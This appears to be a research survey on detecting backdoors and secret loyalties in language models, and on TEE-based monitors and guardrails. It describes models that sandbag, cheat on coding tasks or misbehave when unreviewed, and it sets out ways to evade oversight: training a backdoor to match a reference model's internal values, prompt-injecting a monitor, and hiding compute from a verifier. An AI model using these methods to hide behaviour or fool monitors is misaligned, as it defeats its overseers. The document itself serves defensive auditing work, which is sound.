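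Other methods do very well when researchers already know something about the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with a known trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding an unknown trigger when the bad behaviour was known. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

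Linear probes, which apply a simple formula to a model's internal values, are a partial exception. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers built some of the probes from general contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. The same analysis warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor designed to evade the probe. A probe also works only while the model is processing a triggered input, so it is more useful for watching a live system than for certifying a copy in advance.

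A developer could also try to remove backdoors without finding them first. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that further ordinary training leaves it unchanged. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites more promising experiments with targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised method that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. Any such treatment produces new weights, so the auditor would have to examine the model again and replace the shadow copy.

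### Records of the training run

Reading the training data helps only if the developer actually trained on it. A dishonest developer could show the auditor a clean dataset and train on another. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend auditable records of what went into training and where it came from, along with filters for poisoned content. They call this approach and the other defences they consider significantly underdeveloped. Lamerton and Roger's small experiment measured how well a monitor reads training data but did not test whether records of that data can be trusted.

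A complete record of the data would not be enough by itself. In the random-feature backdoors, the attacker uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. Nobody has shown that such a backdoor would survive the training of a large language model, but recording the seeds would take very little effort.

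The record also has to cover the time between the end of training and the certification of the copy, because someone could edit the weights in that time without leaving any sign in the training data. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing a hash of the weights as soon as training ends. The auditor could then confirm that the certified copy has the same hash, or ask for an account of every change made since.

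## What do copies that differ on purpose add?

An exact copy has the same weights as the live system, so it repeats any favouritism introduced in training. To find that favouritism, a verifier has to compare the model with something that might not share it. The verifier can run the same weights on different software, give the same system different information, or bring in a model with different training. Each comparison can expose influence only in the part the verifier changed, because both sides share the rest.

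### Different software

*MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) describes a system that runs several versions of one model side by side in TEEs and compares their results. The versions do the same calculation in different ways. One might replace an operation with two smaller ones that give the same result, while another uses a different mathematics library or compiler. A bug in one library, or an attack that exploits it, should affect only the versions that use that library.

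MVTEE cuts the model into pieces and compares the versions wherever one piece passes its results to the next. If it compared only the final answers, it would detect a fault late, and the rest of the model might already have hidden it. The cutting software starts with every operation as a separate piece. It then repeatedly picks a random connection and merges the two pieces on either side, with a preference for pieces of similar size, until it reaches the target number. The operator can prepare many sets of cuts and choose among them at random.

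A monitor in its own TEE collects the results at each cut. Different software rounds differently, so the monitor accepts small differences. If three versions return 0.512, 0.513 and 0.871 for the same value, the third is too far off to be explained by rounding. By default, all versions must agree. A faster mode continues once a majority agrees, and reacts later if a slow version disagrees. The default is safer because two versions with the same faulty library could outvote a correct one.

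Qin and Gu measured how MVTEE affected the throughput of seven image classifiers. With one batch processed at a time, running three versions of a single piece cut throughput by 16–56%, and protecting three pieces cut it by 39–64%. When the pieces worked on different batches at once, protecting three pieces changed throughput by between −15% and +11%. This second comparison favors MVTEE because the unprotected model did not overlap batches in this way.

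Qin and Gu go through 11 known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and suggest which kind of version would resist each one. They also discuss an attack on the mathematics library OpenBLAS that would fail against a version using another library. The argument is plausible for bugs in a single component, but the paper doesn't measure how many faults the system catches. Differing versions also don't help with trained-in behaviour, because they all compute the same function. Qin and Gu leave backdoors out of their threat model.

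*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fault split between the chip and the model may not appear when someone tests the model alone. In principle, replay on another chip should reveal the fault if the log includes a request that triggered it and the second chip lacks the hardware half. The second chip would then return the model's normal answer, which would differ from the logged one. If the second chip had the same flaw, it would reproduce the altered answer and the replay would miss the fault.

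### Different information

Some services save money with a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over only if the first answer seems poor. A program called a router decides whether to pay for the next step, and it should use only the question and the results it has already paid for. A faulty router might also use the correct answer, or a stored answer from the large model that it hasn't yet paid for.

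*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hidden information influences a router's decisions by repeating each decision with one hidden item changed. Suppose the small model answers 42 with low confidence, and the router decides not to call the large model. The tester repeats the decision with the same question, small-model answer, confidence, budget and random numbers, but changes the large model's hidden answer from 42 to 57. Nothing the router is supposed to read has changed, so if it now calls the large model, the hidden answer must have influenced it.

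Hu and colleagues compared this test with increasingly thorough checks of the log:

| Check | Faults visible in the log | Unlogged hidden influences |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, number of calls and cost | 0% | 0% |
| Format of the log entries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Format, plus hashes of stored results | 57.5% | 0% |
| All log checks, including order and payment | 99.8% | 0% |
| All log checks, plus replay with changed information | 99.8% | 99.8% |

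The log checks found no hidden influences because the faulty routers never recorded their extra reads. Each log had the right entries in the right order with the right costs, and a router without the fault could have produced the same log. A second run is needed to show that the decision depended on the hidden item.

Changing one item at a time missed every case where the router reacted only to a combination of two. Changing both together caught 99.3% of these cases. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained also depended on a combination. The number of tests grows quickly when testing combinations, since 20 items make 190 pairs.

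None of the honest routers caused a false alarm. But when the two runs used separate random numbers, 7.9% of honest pairs made different decisions. Hu and colleagues had stored all the models' answers in advance, so rounding couldn't change them. A verifier who ran a live language model twice would have to control the rounding as well as the random numbers.

The researchers planted most of the faults themselves, in a system built on two small Qwen models. The log checks alone found 78% of 128 faults taken from the histories of real software projects, and the full audit found 99%. For both figures, the researchers assumed that the recorder's log was accurate.

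Anthropic's engineers used a simple form of this test when they removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time. The test could also expose some trained-in behaviour, such as that of the model that favours the supplier Alder over Birch only when the buyer is a hospital. A verifier could replay a school's request with the same seed, changing only "school" to "hospital". If the model switches to Alder in many such replays, the type of buyer is influencing its choice. One switch would prove little, because changing any word can alter the choice when the model rates the two suppliers almost equally.

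An exact copy is enough for this, even though it shares the loyalty, because the comparison is between two inputs. But the verifier has to think of changing the type of buyer and know that the type shouldn't matter. If the model favoured Alder for every buyer, changing the type would reveal nothing.

### A clean twin

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team trained two nearly identical models, one normal and one with an undesired behaviour. A blue team then had to work out which was which, sometimes with hints from the red team.

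In the first of six rounds, the bad twin classified any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. On ordinary pictures, the twins' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The blue team's best method changed each picture slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, then compared how badly the twins did. It picked the bad twin 82% of the time, and 100% of the time after a hint pointed to trucks, but it couldn't reconstruct the triangle.

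Other methods did worse. Comparing the pixels that most influenced each model gave the right answer for 11 of 15 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Comparing internal features gave the right answer for 9 of 15, and adding random noise to the pictures gave the right answer 58% of the time.

The four rounds with language models gave examples rather than success rates. Without a hint, the blue team got one model to reveal its entire hidden system prompt. The other rounds were harder. One model claimed that incurable diseases had cures. After a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, the blue team found that it wrote more happy endings than its twin. Another model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. After a strong hint, the blue team found this by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to certain book titles. Standard benchmarks gave weak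 signals at best.

A real auditor would have a harder job than the blue team, which knew that exactly one twin was bad and had a clean twin for comparison. A developer could train a clean twin for an auditor, but only by leaving out the data that caused the behaviour, and the developer may not know which data that is.

### An imitation of the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues deal with the missing twin by making one. They train a public model to imitate the suspect's internal values on ordinary prompts, then measure how far the two differ at the last token of each test prompt x:

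score(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x)))

Here r_l and s_l are the lists of internal values at layer l in the imitation and the suspect. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores zero. The method needs about 10,000 ordinary prompts and no generated answers. The auditor must be able to read the suspect's internal values and have a clean public model.

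Besides the eight backdoored models, the researchers tested four with other behaviours. They again scored the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts for relevance, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The ranking scored 0.83–0.90 for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, depending on how they measured the difference. It scored 1.00 for a model that cheated on coding tasks, but nearly all of that model's extra training had concerned graded tasks, which may explain the result. For political censorship, the ranking scored 0.26–0.49 for Qwen2.5 and 0 for a DeepSeek model, which had no relevant groups in its top ten.

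These scores measure how well the ranking works when there is something to find. Some group always comes first, even in a clean model, and a threshold set at the top 5% would mark about 26 of the 518 groups. A person then has to decide whether the marked prompts have anything suspicious in common.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. Their example was a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The attacker trained it to keep its internal values close to those of the public model. The researchers conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without damaging it, and the backdoor did become less reliable at every setting. At one setting, though, it still worked 48% of the time, which would be enough for some attackers, and the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups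 would have missed them.

### A little extra training

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model relearns a hidden behaviour more easily than it learns a new one. The auditor trains a copy of the suspect on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but updates only a small random share, p, of the trainable parameters. Another model then judges how strongly the copy shows the behaviour. The auditor compares this with a copy trained without the limit:

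R = score with a share p trained / score with all parameters trained

A high R means a little training was nearly enough. To interpret it, the auditor needs a control, such as a similar model without the behaviour or an unrelated behaviour taught to the same model. If p is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour. Most successful tests used a p between 3% and 25%.

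Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. They could not distinguish these models from their controls using ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each. After the limited training, every model showed its own behaviour more strongly than its control did. Then, without the controls, they trained each model on all five behaviours, and four of the five learned their own behaviour most easily.

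The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from. In this test, the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For a model biased against AI regulation, they showed an assistant arguing for rapid deployment of advanced AI. But Kane and colleagues chose models whose hidden behaviour was already fairly clear before training, so these were easier cases.

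In the most realistic test, the researchers did not plant the behaviour. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours.

These results show differences between models but don't provide a detection rate. Kane and colleagues also say they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

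| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Twin comparison | A nearly identical clean model, and usually hints | Which twin is probably bad |
| Activation matching | The suspect's internal values and a clean public model | Which prompts to examine |
| Limited training | Permission to fine-tune, examples of the suspected behaviour, and a control | Whether the model learns that behaviour unusually easily |

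Limited training might help find secret loyalties, because the auditor doesn't need to know what activates them. The auditor could train the model to favour each of 200 people in turn, with the others serving as controls. At five values of p, that would take 1,000 short training runs, instead of the 200,000 conversations needed to cover the same people under 50 conditions. Nobody has reported trying this on a narrow loyalty, which may leave too faint a trace to detect.

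If the provider's fine-tuning service allowed partial training, an outsider could do it without seeing the weights. But the provider would run the service, so the outsider would need some assurance that it was training the same model users get.

### Shared ancestors and teachers

A reference model is useful only if it lacks the behaviour being checked for, and many models are related. If a developer builds two products from one base model, a loyalty in the base may survive in both. Comparing a finished model with its base reveals only what later training added. Models from unrelated developers may also share a behaviour if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

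Models can also pass on behaviour through data that looks harmless, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They also proved that if a student model and its teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student closer to the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

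The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different bases. Later that year, Simon Schrodi and colleagues reproduced it in open-weight models and found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. A reference from a different base is therefore fairly safe from this effect, but it could still learn a behaviour from data that shows it openly. For example, it could learn to prefer Alder if a developer trained it on the suspect's purchasing advice.

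Subliminal learning could also weaken activation matching, because the imitation learns from the suspect. If the two have a common ancestor, the imitation might learn the hidden behaviour even from ordinary prompts, and the difference between them would shrink. In the tests by Haselhorst and colleagues, the signal usually levelled off after a few thousand examples and stayed well above the 5% threshold. For some behaviours it fell slightly after 10,000 examples, so training the imitation for much longer could be a mistake.

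Using several references helps only if they are independent. Suppose each of three references has a 20% chance of sharing the suspect's behaviour. The chance that all three share it is 0.8% if they are independent, but 20% if they have a common ancestor that would have passed the behaviour to all of them.

Independence makes the comparison harder, however. When Balappanawar and colleagues compared the internal features of image models trained separately from scratch, they at first found almost nothing in common, presumably because each model's internal values were arranged differently. A model from another developer is less likely than a close relative to share the behaviour, but it is harder to compare because it will differ in many harmless ways.

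### Honest disagreement

Honest models often disagree. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a small Qwen model answered 58.2% of 1,319 mathematics questions correctly on its own, and a system that could also call a larger model answered 72.0% correctly. So on at least 13.7% of the questions, one was right and the other was wrong. Haselhorst and colleagues expect similar differences on sensitive prompts, because developers train their models to refuse different things.

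Suppose a hidden loyalty changes a fraction b of a model's answers. A reference disagrees with a fraction d of the changed answers and a fraction f of the honest ones. The share of disagreements due to the loyalty is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

If the loyalty changed 100 of 100,000 answers, b is 0.001. With d at 90%, the reference disagrees with 90 of those 100. With f at 14%, it also disagrees with 13,986 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about one disagreement in 156 involves the loyalty. Even if honest models disagreed 1% of the time, 11 of every 12 disagreements would not involve the loyalty.

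A verifier can learn more from the pattern of differences across many answers than from single answers. Differences that consistently lean one way are suspicious in a replay, but two honest models may also produce them because of lasting differences in taste, such as one favoring better-known suppliers.

The verifier can allow for taste by checking whether the gap between the models changes with circumstances. Suppose the suspect recommends Alder to 55% of ordinary buyers and the reference recommends it to 48%, a gap of 7 percentage points. For hospitals, the figures are 80% and 49%, a gap of 31 points. A general preference could explain the 7 points common to both cases, but not the extra 24. With 200 requests of each kind sent to each model, chance alone would make the two gaps differ by more than about 13 points only one time in 20.

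The reason could still be innocent, such as a record of Alder supplying hospitals well that only the suspect had read about. To rule this out, the verifier could put both suppliers' records in the prompt or give the suppliers invented names. Invented names would also hide a real loyalty to Alder, so the verifier would also have to swap the real names between the two bids. If the suspect still recommends the bid named "Alder" when Birch has the better record, supplier quality is no longer a good explanation.

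## Can a separate monitor in protected hardware fill the gap?

A verifier who compares two models has to sort through many innocent disagreements. A monitor instead checks whether an answer is acceptable, not whether the declared model produced it, so it could flag trained-in behaviour that passes a replay. Suppose the model that favours Alder recommends it even though Birch has offered the same goods for 20% less. The shadow copy makes the same recommendation, so the replay passes. A monitor that received both bids could flag the recommendation because the bids don't support it.

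A provider with something to hide has a reason to tamper with the monitor, and an honest provider may not want outsiders reading its customers' conversations. Several recent proposals run the monitor in a TEE to address both problems.

### The auditor in a box

A 2026 post, *Auditor in a box*, proposes running an open-weight language model in a TEE to answer agreed questions about private data. Two parties who distrust each other first write a plan that lists the data each will submit, every step of the calculation, and the results the TEE may release. Each step is either a short program or an instruction to a named model. Both parties sign the plan, check the TEE's attestation, and submit their data, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it.

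An ordinary program can control what leaves the box, which limits the damage if the model misbehaves. If that program allows only "yes" or "no", each run releases at most one bit. In the post's example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask what percentage of them are about work. The box checks that the question follows the agreed rules, sorts the messages, and releases only totals.

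One use is safety monitoring with a fixed scope. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, so the AI company can't keep their conversations. It can check only one request at a time and may miss a dangerous project split into harmless-looking requests. Customers worry because the same monitor could search for bioweapons or for political opinions, depending on instructions they never see. In the proposal, the company stores the conversations but encrypts them so that only the box can read them, and the box runs only searches within the scope the customer has signed. The protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* requires new signatures from both sides for any change of scope. According to the post, this is no longer zero retention, since poor security could still expose the stored logs.

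The other use is recurring audits by a third party. An outside evaluator gets access to an AI company's data and part of its code, decides which questions matter, and turns them into automatic checks. One check might test whether the company has trained on certain personal data, and release one bit a week. The evaluator returns periodically to confirm that the checks still connect to the real systems and to look for new questions. These visits are essential because the box can check only what it receives, so it can't detect what the company does elsewhere.

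The box will sometimes flag innocent material. The accused party can then appeal by correcting an error in the data or by proposing a second question that would clear the material. For example, an appeal might show that the name of a public figure is being used as the internal name of a product. A public ledger records failed appeals, so nobody can quietly keep trying until one works. According to the post, this should settle almost any dispute. That seems optimistic, since an innocent company may have no record that proves its innocence.

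Open weights let both parties inspect the monitor, but a company that wanted to cheat could also run the same model on its own machines and search for hidden instructions that make it report nothing wrong (prompt injection). The post suggests choosing at random among several models at run time and letting each party add a secret filter for such instructions. A reader suggested using private models instead, with five auditors from five countries each supplying one and a majority vote deciding what to release.

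A private monitor would need other evidence of its quality. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a method very similar to that of Schnabl and colleagues, in which an enclave tests the secret weights and ties the score to their hash.

### What the tests covered

The box's builders deployed a prototype on commercial confidential-computing hardware, where their example plans ran from start to finish. The demonstration is not secure, since anyone can sign in as both parties and read their data, and nobody with an interest in breaking it has tried to. The post gives no figures for how accurately the model judges conversations.

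*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) offers some evidence on judgment from a different task. An AI auditor reads a private codebase and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, and revealing a 256-bit key would take at least four sessions.

Rowstron tried this on the public code of 21 computer-science papers. Two of the questions were whether the code matched the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When the code was paired with the wrong paper, both answers were always "no". With the right paper, five answers were not the expected "yes", but they seemed correct when Rowstron inspected them.

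Three other questions were only about the code, such as whether it was complete, so swapping the paper should not have changed the answers. But 18 of the 63 answers (29%) did change. Rowstron puts the share below 20%, which matches these counts only if the total includes the questions about the paper. He says the changed answers were mostly borderline cases.

The test emulated the TEE and sent the code to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model that ran outside it. Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand. The results suggest that a powerful model can recognise a codebase that clearly doesn't match its paper, but they don't show that a small model inside an enclave could detect a subtle bias.

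### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks what an AI agent reads, does or writes, and blocks what breaks its rules. People who use an agent through a messaging service can't tell whether its developer really runs the guardrail it advertises. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, give developers a way to prove it:

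1. The developer loads a public program, which includes the guardrail and its settings, into an enclave. The hardware measures this program.
2. The developer then adds the private agent, including its system prompt. The hardware doesn't measure this part, so it can stay secret. The public program passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail.
3. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement containing the measurement and d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's input and r is the answer.
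4. The user checks the attestation against the public program and recalculates d.

The developer can change the agent without a new audit. In the scheme by Schnabl and colleagues, a changed model would need one.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the hardware. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text safe or unsafe, which they tried on the ToxicChat dataset. The other was Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web, and they tried it on FacTool-KBQA. The average times were:

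| Step | Without the TEE | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check, ToxicChat | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer, ToxicChat | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki check, FacTool-KBQA | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the answer, FacTool-KBQA | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing the attestation took another 0.1 seconds. The paper's introduction gives an average increase of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but all four rows average 30%. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much ($0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104) because the enclave must hold the whole system in memory. The difference is only about $130 a month.

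The researchers also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the delivered answer in 100. Verification caught every change. Working hashes and signatures should always catch such changes, so this mainly confirms that the researchers built the system correctly. It is weak evidence about whether the system would stop an attacker who looks for a way around the guardrail.

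The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the items it marked as unsafe were safe. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

The prototype also attested less than its name suggests. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that called it but not the model itself. In the Telegram demonstration, the signed data left out the user's input, so a user could prove that the agent had written "No" but not which question it was answering.

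### Three separate claims

An attested monitor can easily give the impression that three things are true, but attestation supports only the claim in the top row:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor ran unaltered | Attestation of its code, weights and settings | The measurement leaves out a setting that matters |
| It received everything relevant | An independent record of the traffic | The provider sends some requests to an unmonitored server |
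| Its judgment was right | Tests on known cases, including attempts to fool it | It misses a harmful answer or flags a good one |

Even the monitor's integrity takes work to establish. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) analyses these problems. It came from a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does not necessarily share the author's views. The paper cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed gaps in the measurement. For instance, a start-up option outside the measurement could turn off a check while the attestation stayed valid. An attacker who takes over the operating system after launch may also be able to change the monitor.

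Coverage is harder because an attestation describes only one virtual machine. The same computer could run a second virtual machine without the monitor, and neither could detect the other. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, it would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

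An individual customer can solve part of this problem, because Jin and colleagues' attestation can come with each answer and the customer's software could reject any answer without one. A verifier responsible for the whole service doesn't receive the answers, so it needs another way to know what the monitor missed. Gloria Z suggests measuring power and network use, replaying random samples, and running unannounced tests of which model is in a GPU's memory. The network taps that Cankaya proposes would also record the traffic. A reader of *Auditor in a box* objected that companies could easily tamper with the data they submit, and suggested letting the box query the data centre itself.

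OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company monitors all use of the model with tools in its external deployment. This coverage is broad, but ordinary customers have only the company's statement as evidence of it.

A monitor's judgment depends on both its capability and what it can learn from the material it reads. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's, partly because it is less likely to contain incriminating information.

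### Objections to relying on the hardware

The physical attacks on memory are a serious problem for any monitor that the provider hosts. Gloria Z describes further attacks that need only software, such as making a processor reveal protected data while it predicts which instructions come next. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, a chip's performance counters could help a verifier find undeclared work, but researchers have used them to extract secrets from enclaves.

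Gloria Z is most concerned about the chip vendor, because outsiders have almost no way to inspect how it makes its chips or handles the keys that every attestation depends on.

Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic. Engineers can fix most of the known weaknesses one by one, as they do with other complex systems. Several projects publish open designs for security chips, and some are already used in products such as Chromebooks. Several parties could share control of the keys, or a chip could derive its identity from tiny manufacturing differences instead of a vendor-installed key. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to offer private AI services, so they have commercial reasons to make them trustworthy.

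Commercial demand probably won't produce protection strong enough for treaties, because ordinary customers don't need to defend against a hostile state that controls the building. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from defending against such an adversary. *Beyond Training* (2026) also reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers TEE-protected inference through its developer API, though it expects that providers could comply if a regulator required this within two or three years.

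Readers of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* raised other objections. One reader thinks the Linux kernel is harder to audit than the chip, because chip designers know they can't easily fix mistakes later and so keep their designs simpler. The reader also thinks a law could make vendors show their designs to outside experts in confidence.

Another reader feared that governments would turn any monitoring system into a surveillance tool, however well it protected privacy at first. The reply was that people already tell AI assistants very personal things, protected by little more than the company's good behaviour, and a TEE would protect them better. Both points are reasonable. A signed plan would show customers that someone wanted to widen the monitoring, but would not help them if a law forced them to sign.

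Trusting the chip vendor is a fairly small concession for a customer checking a hosting company, because the vendor has little reason to help the host cheat.

### Bias that no single answer reveals

A monitor with perfect judgment could still miss a biased model if it judged each answer separately. Suppose a purchasing service makes 10,000 choices between Alder and Birch. In 9,800 of them, one bid is clearly better and the model picks it. Each company has the better bid in about half of these cases. In the other 200, the bids are equally good. A fair model would recommend Alder in about 100 of these, but this model is loyal to Alder and recommends it in 150. Each of those 150 recommendations is reasonable by itself, so the monitor would flag none of them.

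The bias doesn't show in the overall total either. Alder wins 5,050 times instead of the expected 5,000, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about one time in six. But among the 200 close cases, a fair model would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing Alder 150 times.

An auditor in a box could make this comparison without revealing any conversations. For each conversation, the model would report whether the bids were about equal and which company the assistant recommended. A simple program would then count the close cases and release one total for each company.

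The sorting doesn't have to be very accurate. If the monitor wrongly included 200 clear cases, split evenly between the companies, Alder would have 250 of 400 recommendations. A fair model would still have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing that result. Errors that favour one company are much more harmful. A monitor that shared the loyalty might treat some of Alder's wins in close cases as clearly deserved and leave them out. If it left out 100 of the 150, each company would have 50 and the bias would disappear from the count. The monitor therefore needs the same independence from the suspect model as a reference model does.

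The verifier might not know which supplier the model favours. With 200 suppliers, the box could still give a single yes-or-no answer on whether the model chose any supplier in at least 65% of that supplier's close cases. If each supplier had 200 close cases, a fair model would cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time, while a supplier that the model favoured 75% of the time would almost certainly reach the limit. Lowering the limit to 60% would raise the chance of a false alarm to more than 40%, because any of the 200 suppliers could reach it by luck.

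A narrower loyalty leaves much less evidence. Suppose the model favours Alder only when the buyer is a hospital, and hospitals account for eight of the 200 close cases. Alder would win about six of the eight, which would happen by chance about one time in seven. The service would have to handle nearly 40,000 requests to collect the 30 or so cases needed to notice a bias this strong.
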